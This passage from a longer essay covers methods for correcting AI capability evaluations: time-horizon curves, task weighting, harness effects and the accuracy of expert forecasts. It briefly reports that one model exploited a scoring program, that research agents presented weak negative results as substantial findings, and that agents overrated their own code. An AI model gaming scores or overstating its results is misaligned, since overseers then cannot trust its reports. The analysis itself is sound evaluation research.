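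Reanalysing existing runs can correct some of the error in a curve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped the assumption that tasks get steadily harder for AI as the logarithm of human time rises. He fitted a flexible curve to the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks and found that difficulty hardly changes between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30, then rises almost as METR assumed. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The small change in difficulty between 2 and 30 minutes also fits poorly with the constant failure rate per minute that Ord proposed, under which a system with a 30-minute horizon would complete about 95% of two-minute tasks but only 50% of half-hour tasks.

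Fithian's horizons predict left-out results better than the standard ones, so this correction works on METR's own tasks. But better prediction there can't show whether those tasks resemble the work a reader cares about. METR's interval can't show this either, because resampling the suite only produces more suites of the kind METR already builds.

### Correcting the mix of tasks

A suite can contain the right kinds of task in the wrong proportions. Evaluators can correct this by weighting the results, as in the earlier importance sampling example with company networks.

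Suppose a suite has 30 optimisation tasks and 10 debugging tasks, and a model completes 24 of the former and 3 of the latter. Its average score is 67.5%. If a company's work is 20% optimisation and 80% debugging, the estimate for that company should be

0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 30% = 40%.

The correction is large and requires no judgment about the model, but it makes the estimate less precise because most of the weight now falls on ten tasks. With one run per task, the standard error rises from about 7 percentage points to 12. An evaluator who knew the target mix in advance would have done better to build more debugging tasks.

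Often nobody knows the target mix of tasks. METR acknowledges that the population of tasks its suite is meant to represent is not very well defined. Companies could estimate their own mix from records of how their staff use AI, but those records leave out work that staff don't yet give to AI.

Weighting also fails when the suite contains no tasks of an important kind. METR found that time horizons on visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than on software tasks, partly because models perceive screens poorly. Reweighting the software tasks could not have revealed this gap. The categories used for weighting must also predict success. OpenAI found that the price of freelance programming jobs didn't correlate with whether a model could do them, so weighting by price would barely have changed the estimate.

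### Choosing a small set of tasks that represents a large one

An evaluator who can run only a few tasks may be able to choose ones that represent the whole suite. In November 2026, Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues tested this in *Evaluating More with Less* on ten benchmarks for AI agents, using published results for 12 to 101 agents on each. They compared 14 ways of choosing tasks without running the agent, and measured how far the success rate on the chosen tasks was from the rate on the full benchmark.

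The most accurate strategy overall was category partition. It groups tasks by features such as type, software project, length and whether the description contains an error message. It then cycles through the groups, taking the longest remaining task from each. With 20% of the tasks, it had the lowest median error on five of the ten benchmarks. Adaptive random selection, which keeps adding tasks whose descriptions differ most from those already chosen, was best on two. So was boundary value selection, which prefers tasks with extreme features, such as very long descriptions. This table gives median errors in percentage points for five of the benchmarks:

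| Benchmark | Random | Category partition | Adaptive random | Boundary value | Hardest tasks, as judged by a language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench-Verified (software repair) | 3.3 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 8.2 | 25.8 |
| CORE-Bench Hard (reproducing research) | 9.3 | 4.4 | 9.4 | 11.1 | 15.6 |
| Online-Mind2Web (using websites) | 4.8 | 1.7 | 4.5 | 14.6 | 26.5 |
| USACO (competitive programming) | 4.2 | 13.8 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 29.3 |
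| TAU-bench Airline (customer service) | 10.8 | 13.0 | 11.0 | 4.0 | 14.0 |

Testing GPT-5.2 Codex, an OpenAI model, on all 500 SWE-Bench-Verified tasks cost $225. Testing it on 100 tasks chosen by category partition cost $47 and gave a success rate within 0.8 points of the rate on all 500.

An evaluator with a new benchmark doesn't know which strategy will suit it. Category partition, for example, more than halved the error on CORE-Bench Hard but more than tripled it on USACO. Asgari and colleagues also count all the chosen tasks equally even though the groups differ greatly in size, which may be a weakness. SWE-Bench-Verified has 89 groups, and the five largest contain 35% of the tasks. A selection of 100 takes one task from every group and then 11 more, so those five groups supply at most ten. Weighting each group by its size would correct the imbalance but would make the estimate somewhat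 less precise.

Random selection is never the best strategy in the table, but it has no bias and its typical error is predictable. For a random sample of 100 of 500 tasks and a success rate of 73%, sampling theory gives an average error of 3.2 points, almost exactly what Asgari and colleagues observed. Random selection also significantly outperformed every strategy based on estimated difficulty.

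Choosing only the hardest tasks is a natural mistake for evaluators of strong models, because easy tasks seem uninformative. This approach is good for finding failures. On SWE-Bench-Verified, it yielded a median of 53 failures in 100 tasks, compared with 27 for random selection. Read as an estimate, however, that result would make a typical agent appear to fail about twice as often as it does. Weighting can't correct this afterwards, because the easy tasks had no chance of being selected.

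Asgari and colleagues measure how well a subset represents its benchmark. If the benchmark consists of tidy tasks, even a perfectly representative subset will give only the success rate on tidy tasks.

### Correcting for the harness

A weak harness is harder to correct for than a wrong mix of tasks, because the evaluator can't reweight the runs toward a better harness that none of them used. The evaluator needs to measure how much the harness changes the results by running the same model on the same tasks in both harnesses.

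METR did this when it moved from Vivaria, its own testing software, to Inspect, which AISI developed. It ran five models on its older task suite in each:

| Model | Horizon in Vivaria | Horizon in Inspect | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes | −35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 59 minutes | +5% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 78 minutes | −17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 minutes | 164 minutes | +34% |
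| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 270 minutes | −7% |

On average, the move from Vivaria to Inspect shortened horizons by about 6%. But the changes for individual models typically differed from that average by a factor of about 1.3 in either direction, so a correction calculated from four of these models would predict the fifth poorly. Some of this variation is due to chance differences between runs, and METR found statistically significant differences in task scores only for GPT-4o and o3. METR also compared three models on the new suite and found very small gaps. For example, o3's horizon was 116 minutes in Vivaria and 119 in Inspect.

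These results suggest that the choice between two competent general-purpose harnesses matters less than the choice of tasks. Other settings can matter more than the harness. For the programming model DeepSWE-preview, changing the harness shifted the log-odds of success by only about 0.14, while lowering the temperature to zero shifted them by about 0.6. The four-run example assumed a larger shift of 1 for the weak harness, but that harness had a fault that cut off test results.

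A harness may also suit some models and not others. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) chose OpenClaw, which works with models from several developers. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex couldn't use it effectively in a pilot run, so they switched to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. In further pilots, they ran Opus 4.8 without its step-by-step reasoning, and its papers were too poor to send to the expert reviewers. With reasoning set to extra high, it read the literature more thoroughly and wrote much better. They then asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the harness using records of the pilots, but its changes did little to fix the main problems.

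Measuring the shift between a weak harness and a good one takes many runs. If a model succeeds 25% of the time in the weak harness and 48% in the good one, measuring the shift in log-odds with a standard deviation of 0.5 takes about 37 runs in each. An evaluator who could make 37 runs of a week-long task in the good harness would no longer need the weak harness or the correction. A measured shift is useful mainly when it can be measured on short tasks and applied to long ones. This assumes that the good harness helps equally on both, which may not hold because long runs give the weak harness more chances to lose something important.

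### Self-contained tasks with automatic scoring

Almost all tasks in a typical suite share certain features. METR's tasks, for example, come with clear instructions, need no knowledge of an existing project, and involve no conversation with a colleague or manager. A program scores the result. If real work lacks these features, neither weighting nor a better harness will help, because the suite contains no comparable tasks.

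Evaluators can sometimes correct part of the difference. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* describes a small experiment with real changes to METR's software. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and AI systems succeeded at the rates predicted from the contractors' times. METR times people who are new to the task, so a 12-hour horizon might correspond to 40 minutes to 2.4 hours of work for someone who knows the project. This conversion is useful for an employer, but it rests on a few tasks from one organisation.

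METR's researchers also scored longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether the situation changes while the system is working. Among tasks of the same length, systems did worse on the messier ones. An evaluator could fit this relationship and use it to estimate success on messier work. But if real projects are messier than anything in the suite, the evaluator would have to extrapolate beyond the data. The relationship would also be based entirely on tasks scored by a program.

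Automatic scoring introduces a bias that is especially hard to remove. Developers train models extensively on problems that a program can check, so models are likely to be better at such problems than at work that needs a person's judgement. One of METR's researchers points out that METR's automatically scored tasks would have to be more realistic than the developers' own training tasks to avoid any overestimate of real ability. Systems can also exploit the scoring program, as GPT-5.6 Sol did.

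The remedy is to add tasks whose results people judge. In the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. These tasks show a weakness that more runs of the older suite would not have revealed, but they don't establish how much to reduce a time horizon.

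### Two real research projects

Kirgis and colleagues went further and tested agents on research that people were already doing. They found two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public, so an agent couldn't find the answers online. They gave an agent the central question of each paper and asked it to write its own paper. The original authors, who had spent months on the same question, then graded the result as they would a submission.

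One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is working with data unlike the examples it was given. For each project, Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model usage, extra computing power for experiments and full internet access.

The authors rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents did all the engineering without help, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing rented machines that kept crashing. They began with hypotheses similar to the authors' own, but abandoned the ambitious ones after small, weak tests and wrote up the negative results as if they were substantial findings. The agent in the persona project had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents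 added caveats instead of starting again, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

This test is much closer than a suite of coding tasks to the work that matters for automating AI research. However, two failures in two attempts are compatible with a success rate of up to 84%. More cases would be hard to add, because each requires a suitable unpublished paper and days of an expert's time.

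The rejections also don't contradict METR's horizons. For a model with a 12-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6, roughly the values for Opus 4.6, METR's curve predicts a success rate of about 20% on a task that takes a person three weeks and 10% on one that takes three months. This extends the curve well beyond its data, since the suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours. At those rates, two failures are the most likely result even if open-ended research is no harder than coding of the same length. The records of the runs are better evidence that the kind of work mattered, because if length alone were the problem, one might expect the engineering to break down as well.

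It is also unclear how much the set-up contributed. A fault in OpenClaw forced 14 restarts in one project and five in the other, and the agent lost some of its accumulated context each time. The papers were similarly poor despite this difference. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, and saw nearly all the same failures, which makes a faulty harness a less likely explanation. But they changed the model and the harness together and spent less time refining the second set-up, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the model or the harness.

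Human grading may also be biased. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the problem. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control. Before the runs, they surveyed twelve collaborators with varied views, whose median estimate of the chance of at least a "weak accept" was 30%. They have released the reviews, and other experts can judge one of the two papers.

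AI reviewers could make such tests cheaper, but this study gives little reason to rely on them yet. The reviewer built into the agents' set-up never accepted a draft, while an outside tool recommended accepting early versions of both papers. Both papers were bad, so the stricter reviewer may have been right only because it rejects everything.

### What would settle the question

Corrections would be most useful if the gap between test tasks and real work stayed about the same across models. Evaluators could then measure the gap on existing models and use it to correct results for new ones. The evidence on whether the gap is stable conflicts. METR's 2025 paper found that systems were improving at similar rates on messier and tidier tasks, which suggests a stable gap. Naam argues from OpenAI's internal data that the gap is growing every month. But METR's messier tasks were still scored automatically,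 and Naam compares real use with forecasts as well as with test results. He also had little data from Anthropic, which has published less detail about its internal use.

A direct test would start with a defined population of real work, such as all the projects that a software company began in a given year. Researchers would pick projects at random and have several older models attempt them and a standard suite of tasks, with the same harness and budget. The people who needed the work would grade it. The researchers would then calculate a correction from the older models' results, use it to predict how a new model would do on the real projects, and publish the prediction before the new model attempted them.

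Such a test is feasible but expensive. If a model completed 50% of suite tasks and 25% of real projects of similar length, researchers would need about 58 of each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At $3,000 per project, the real projects alone would cost $174,000 per model, excluding grading. Estimating the gap precisely enough to use as a correction would require a larger sample.

A cheaper experiment could test corrections for the harness. Evaluators would run several models on short and medium-length tasks in both a weak and a good harness, then check whether the shift in performance on the short tasks predicts the shift on the longer ones. If it does, the evaluator with four runs of a week-long task could estimate the effect of a good harness from tasks that take an hour. Otherwise, they would have to run the long task in a good harness, ask experts to estimate the shift,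 or report only a bound.

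## How accurate are expert estimates?

An evaluator who asks experts to estimate the effect of a good harness needs to know how far to trust their answer. This is the other question on which the five views differ. People who would report the panel's 60% must believe that panels are usually close, while those who would combine it with the runs have to say how close panels usually are.

Experts estimate several things in capability evaluation, including how long a task takes a person, how well a system does now, and how well later systems will do. Accuracy in one doesn't establish accuracy in another. A programmer who can tell that a job will take two days may not know whether a model could do it, and someone who knows what today's models can do may predict next year's poorly.

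### How long tasks take people

METR's time horizon depends on how long each task takes a human. When nobody has completed a task under timed conditions, a researcher estimates the time, sometimes after consulting an expert. In March 2026, METR checked some of these estimates against times it had measured later. About 80% of the estimates were within a factor of 4 of the true length, so a task estimated at four hours could take one hour or 16. Timing one person wasn't much more accurate, because people work at such different speeds. About 80% of single timed attempts were within a factor of 3 of the true length.

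METR models both errors as lognormal noise:

recorded time = true time × e^*ε*,

where *ε* follows a bell curve centred on zero. A recorded time is then as likely to be double the true time or more as it is to be half or less. The standard deviation of *ε* is 0.78 for one timed attempt and 1.05 for an estimate. A bell curve has 80% of its values within 1.28 standard deviations of the centre, and e^(1.28 × 0.78) is 2.7 while e^(1.28 × 1.05) is 3.8, which gives the factors of about 3 and 4. If *n* people complete the task, METR takes the geometric mean of their times and the standard deviation falls to 0.78/√*n*. With four people, 80% of the averages are within a factor of about 1.6.

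On these figures, a researcher's estimate is worth a little more than half a timed attempt, since (0.78/1.05)² is 0.55. That is a good result, because an estimate costs far less than paying someone to do the task. But METR could check estimates only for tasks that somebody had completed. Most of the longest tasks in its suite have no measured time, and the estimates for those may be worse.

Even random errors tend to make the longest estimates too high, because few tasks in the suite take 16 hours and many shorter ones could be mistakenly estimated at 16 hours. Suppose the true times centre on one hour, with a standard deviation of 1.5 on the log scale. For a task estimated at 16 hours, the same kind of weighting as in a hierarchical model gives a best guess of 16^0.67, or about 6.4 hours. The exponent is *B* = 1.5²/(1.5² + 1.05²) = 0.67, where 1.05 is the standard deviation of the estimation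 errors on the log scale.

Noise in the recorded task times tends to lengthen the 50% horizons of the strongest models, because a model that completes an easier task recorded as taking 16 hours gets credit for 16 hours of work. The noise tends to shorten 80% horizons, because a model that fails a hard task with too short a recorded time appears to have failed an easy one.

In the first of two corrections, METR capped every task's length at eight hours, which cut the 50% horizons of recent models by 10% to 15%. Some horizons stayed above eight hours, so gross overestimates of a few long tasks can't be the only reason the horizons are long.

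The other correction is called SIMEX (simulate and extrapolate). METR can't remove the noise from its task times, but it can add more and see what happens. It added noise with *λ* times the existing variance, made 200 noisy copies of the data at each level, and recalculated the horizons. It then fitted

horizon with added noise/observed horizon = e^(*βλ*)

and set *λ* to −1, which stands for taking away the noise already there. For Claude Opus 4.6, this reduced the 50% horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours and 38 minutes. The value of *β* is therefore about 0.45, which means that doubling the noise would have lengthened the horizon by about 57%.

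The correction brought different curves closer together. With the same slope for all models, Opus 4.6's horizon was about 8 hours and 20 minutes before the correction and 7 hours and 51 minutes after it, close to the corrected figure from the standard curve. This is mildly reassuring, but SIMEX extrapolates to a level of noise for which there are no data. When METR added as much noise as it thought the data already contained, the change in Opus 4.6's horizon ranged from nothing to an increase of 150%. Overall, METR judged that noise might inflate the 50% horizons of the strongest models enough to justify a cut of about 30%, but it couldn't rule out any cut from 0% to 60%. For a 12-hour horizon, that range is about 5 to 12 hours. METR's published intervals don't include this uncertainty.

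Neither correction helps if the human times are all wrong in the same direction. Critics argue that METR's human baselines are weak because the people it timed had too little incentive to do well. A curve fitted to these people's results puts their success rate at only 22% on the longest tasks. This matters a great deal for direct comparisons between models and people, such as estimates of the task length beyond which people are more reliable than the model. For Claude Opus 4.5, that length was 444 billion minutes, or about 845,000 years, but it falls to 36 minutes if we assume that well-motivated people would do about twice as well on the longest tasks.

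The ordinary 50% horizon is less fragile because it depends on how long people took, not how often they succeeded. Unmotivated people probably work slowly, which would make the horizons too long. But METR calculates times only from people who finished, and if the slowest people tend to give up, the recorded times for hard tasks are too short. The critics have shown that the baselines are uncertain, but not that the horizons are too long overall.

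### How well systems do now

The best evidence on how accurately experts judge AI's present ability comes from a METR trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen developers did 246 tasks of about two hours each on large software projects they regularly contributed to. They forecast the effect of AI on each task, and METR then decided at random whether they could use AI for it.

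The developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and outside experts also predicted a speed-up. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI (interval 2% to 39% longer). After doing the work, the developers still thought AI had saved them about 20% of their time, even though they were experts judging their own work on code they knew well.

The ratio of time with AI to time without it was about 1.6 times what the developers had forecast. As a ratio, this error is smaller than a typical error in estimating how long a task takes. But errors in task estimates partly cancel over many tasks, whereas this was an error in the average, so asking more developers of the same kind would probably not have removed it.

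The developer trial measured how much a tool helped skilled people, rather than how often a system succeeds on its own. That is closer to what Murray and colleagues asked their panel, which was how much a language model would help criminals. The panel was sharply divided on the hardest puzzle, and people in the developer trial broadly agreed but were still wrong.

From August 2025, METR (2026) ran a second trial with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. AI now appeared to cut working time by 18% for the returning developers, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the new developers, the apparent reduction was 4%, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR considers these results unreliable and thinks they probably understate how much time AI saves. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and METR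 had also reduced the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks where AI was forbidden. Some worked on other things while an agent was running and found it hard to report how long each task took.

METR now thinks that AI probably speeds developers up, so the 19% slowdown is a poor guide to current tools. The finding that developers in early 2025 misjudged the effect still stands. But measurements can be biased too. The second trial was missing many of the tasks that its participants expected AI to help with most.

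Some evidence suggests that those expectations were informative. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reanalysed the second trial and found speed-ups from 5% to 25%, depending on the task and developer. The estimated speed-up was 12% on tasks where developers had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, compared with 5% on other tasks. If this difference is real, developers can partly tell which tasks suit AI even when they are wrong about how much it helps.

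### What staff surveys measure

A survey costs much less than a trial, but small changes in wording, such as asking about the speed of work instead of its value, can alter the answers. Suppose a researcher works 40 hours in a week and spends four of them using AI to make charts that would have taken 40 hours without it, and that the researcher would not otherwise have made. The same week's work would have taken 76 hours without AI, so the gain in speed is 1.9x. If the charts hardly matter, AI added almost no value to the week's work, and could even have reduced it.

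In spring 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI increased the speed and value of their work. The median estimate was 3x for speed and between 1.4x and 2x for value, depending on which of three questions about value they answered. One asked how long they would have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as the previous month's. Another asked how many copies of them, working without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them.

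The respondents estimated their gain in value a year earlier at 1.3x. The developer trial had found a slowdown at around that time, but it studied different people and measured time instead of value. METR also examined seven people who claimed gains of at least 10x on two or more questions. It could see public results of the work for two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff gave the lowest figures of any group, perhaps because they knew about the trial and corrected, or overcorrected, for the usual optimism. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the sample may also be unrepresentative.

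Developers have used similar surveys to decide whether a model is dangerous. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic asked 16 staff whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its harness and tools. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) criticises both the wording and the follow-up. The lowest possible answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 1% had to choose the same option as someone who put it at 45%. The question's heading referred to capabilities that "we don't expect to see", which may have encouraged low answers.

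Five of the 16 initially gave a higher answer. After Anthropic asked those five to clarify what they meant, 15 people were in the lowest category. The remaining person had never answered the question directly. Some of the five had probably misread the question, as two of Murray and colleagues' experts did. But rechecking only the alarming answers corrects those that are mistakenly high and misses those that are mistakenly low. METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but it relied on its own evaluations and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating research.

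Anthropic ran a similar survey of 18 staff for Claude Mythos Preview's system card, its report on the model's abilities and risks. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the harness. Anthropic didn't follow up this time, but suspected that the numbers would have fallen if it had.

Anthropic's technical staff also reported how much more productive Mythos Preview made them, with a geometric mean of about 4x. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, objects that Anthropic didn't publish the question. Redwood would ask how much faster all technical staff would have to work, at everything they do, to make up for losing AI. Its low-confidence guess was about 1.55x. If the true answer were 4x, it would expect AI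 to automate coding in about 1.3 years instead of four. Without Anthropic's question, readers can't tell whether Redwood and Anthropic's staff disagree about the model or only about the meaning of "productivity".

Anthropic did check one kind of staff judgement. In the first weeks of internal use, several people claimed that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution by itself. Anthropic looked into each claim and found that the contribution was real, but smaller than first thought or different in kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach a person had specified. Anthropic admits that it concentrated on positive claims, so it could have missed contributions that staff underrated.

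In July 2026, Anthropic judged that a later model, Claude Opus 5, was also not close to substituting for its research staff. Judgements like this are hard to score because nobody has agreed what a model would have to do to prove them wrong.

### Systems' estimates of their own success

An evaluator could also ask the system for an estimate. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of changes to real software that typically involve several files. For each task, a separate agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success before the work began, after seeing the finished code, and after being told to look for bugs in that code. The table gives the average estimates.

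| Model | Actual success rate | Estimate before the work | Estimate after the work | Estimate when looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

Every average estimate was too high. The agents gave at least a 70% chance of success on 62% of the tasks where the model failed, but less than a 30% chance on only 11% of the tasks where it succeeded.

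The Brier score is a stricter test. It averages (estimate − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for success and 0 for failure, so lower is better. The agents that judged finished code scored 0.40 for GPT-5.2-Codex, 0.65 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.36 for Claude Opus 4.5. Giving each model's actual success rate as the estimate for every task would have scored 0.23, 0.17 and 0.20, respectively. Instructing the agents to look for bugs improved their scores, but all three were still worse than these.

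Kaddour and colleagues fitted a formula that converts GPT-5.2-Codex's stated probabilities into observed success rates, which reduced the typical gap between the two from 42 percentage points to 1. This easily corrects the average, but it can't make the agent better at telling good code from bad. In random pairs of one successful and one failed attempt, the agent had given the successful one the higher estimate only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Because the agent separates them so poorly, most of the corrected estimates must be close to 35%, the overall success rate, which an evaluator could calculate from the runs without asking the agent.

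Predictions were also unreliable when the models agreed. Before the work began, all three models made the same prediction about whether the attempt would succeed in 87% of cases, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

Despite these results, language models can make some estimates well. The panels that Lorenz and Fritz simulated estimated hidden benchmark scores well, but they could use similar agents' results. Predicting an agent's average score from other averages is easier than judging whether one piece of code works.

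### How well later systems will do

Forecasts of time horizons are unusually easy to score because METR keeps publishing new horizons. In late 2025, about a dozen METR staff predicted, in an informal poll, the longest horizon METR would report by the end of 2026. The longest published at the time was 2 hours and 42 minutes, for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, made her own forecast in January 2026 and had revised it by early March. In her explanation on the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026), she noted that Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of METR's 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time.

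METR's November 2026 update put the strongest models at about one working week, or roughly 40 hours. The forecasts compare with it as follows:

| Forecast for the end of 2026 | Made | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| METR staff: 68% chance of more than 16 hours | Late 2025 | Apparently correct |
| METR staff: 29% chance of more than 32 hours | Late 2025 | Apparently happened |
| Cotra: median of 24 hours, with a 60% range of 15 to 40 | January 2026 | Outcome near the top of the range |
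| Cotra: more than 100 hours | Early March 2026 | Not reached, but still open |

All of these results are hard to interpret. METR changed its task suite during the year and added open-ended tasks, and the staff poll applied only if METR was still reporting something comparable. The staff also thought there was a substantial chance the question would have no clear answer.

Taken at face value, the outcome was slightly higher than most forecasters expected. In January, Cotra gave a 20% chance of a horizon above 40 hours, so a result near 40 hours is an ordinary miss. Less than two months later, she thought a horizon above 100 hours was likely, and that revision may turn out to be the larger error. If her January uncertainty followed a lognormal curve, she had originally given such a horizon only about a 1% chance. She was responding to real evidence, but it was weak because METR's interval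 for Opus 4.6 was very wide.

The two questions in the staff poll also depend on a single outcome, the length of the longest horizon, so they provide little evidence of how well METR's staff forecast in general.

Other forecasts have not yet been resolved. In March, Cotra put the chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2026 at about 10%. METR's survey respondents expected their gain in value to reach 2.5x by March 2027, but another survey could check this only against the gain they report then. The epidemic risk estimates that the Forecasting Research Institute collected from biosecurity experts may never be scored, because such epidemics are so rare.

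### Whether the errors run in one direction

The evidence doesn't support applying a single correction, such as a discount for optimism, to all expert estimates. Developers overestimated how much their tools helped them, and agents overrated their own work. Forecasters mostly underestimated how far horizons would rise during 2026, although Cotra's revised forecast may be too high. The same person can easily overestimate current models while underestimating how much models will improve in the next year.

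Small samples make the accuracy of expert estimates even harder to judge. Kirgis and colleagues' collaborators had given AI-written papers a median 30% chance of at least a "weak accept", and both papers failed. If the results were independent and each paper did have a 30% chance, both would fail about half the time, so the two failures don't show that the estimate was too optimistic.

In the four-run example, the panel was judging a current model with tools that nobody had tried. The developer trial and the agents' estimates are the closest comparisons. They give some reason to suspect that 60% is too high, but they don't show by how much. Subtracting the developers' 40 points would make no sense, because a change in working time is not a success rate. The panel also had a specific reason to expect improvement, since the weak harness had cut off the model's test results.

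### What record would justify giving experts weight

Cooke's method scores experts on cases with known answers. These scores would show how much weight the experts' estimates deserve if the cases were similar enough to the one being estimated. For the panel in the example, a suitable case is predicting how well an earlier model would do on a long task with good tools, before anyone had run it that way. Predicting how long tasks take humans, or the next time horizon METR will report, wouldn't be similar enough.

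A short track record leaves the weight that a panel's opinion deserves very uncertain. Suppose a panel's errors on ten independent cases have a standard deviation of 1 in log-odds, which makes its opinion as informative as about four runs at a success rate near 60%. With only ten cases, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from 0.69 to 1.83, so the opinion could be worth between one run and nine. With 40 cases, the range narrows to between about two and a half runs and six.

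Evaluators should also compare the panel with a simple rule that uses no experts, such as assuming that good tools improve the new model's performance as much as they improved the last one's. Without a comparison to a constant guess, the agents' estimates in Kaddour and colleagues' study would have looked informative on some tasks, even though they were worse than that guess.

Organisations that already run evaluations could build such a record with little extra work. Before each evaluation, they would fix the harness, budget and scoring rule, and a few staff would write down the probability that the system will succeed at each task. They would then publish these predictions alongside the results, and would have to include the evaluations they predicted poorly.

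The predictions would also need to cover many models. If a new model is stronger than the panel expected, the panel will underestimate it on most tasks. With a correlation of 0.3 between the errors on different tasks, 300 predictions about one model give only as much information about the panel's average error as three or four independent predictions. One prediction for each of ten models would give more, if the panel's errors were independent across models.
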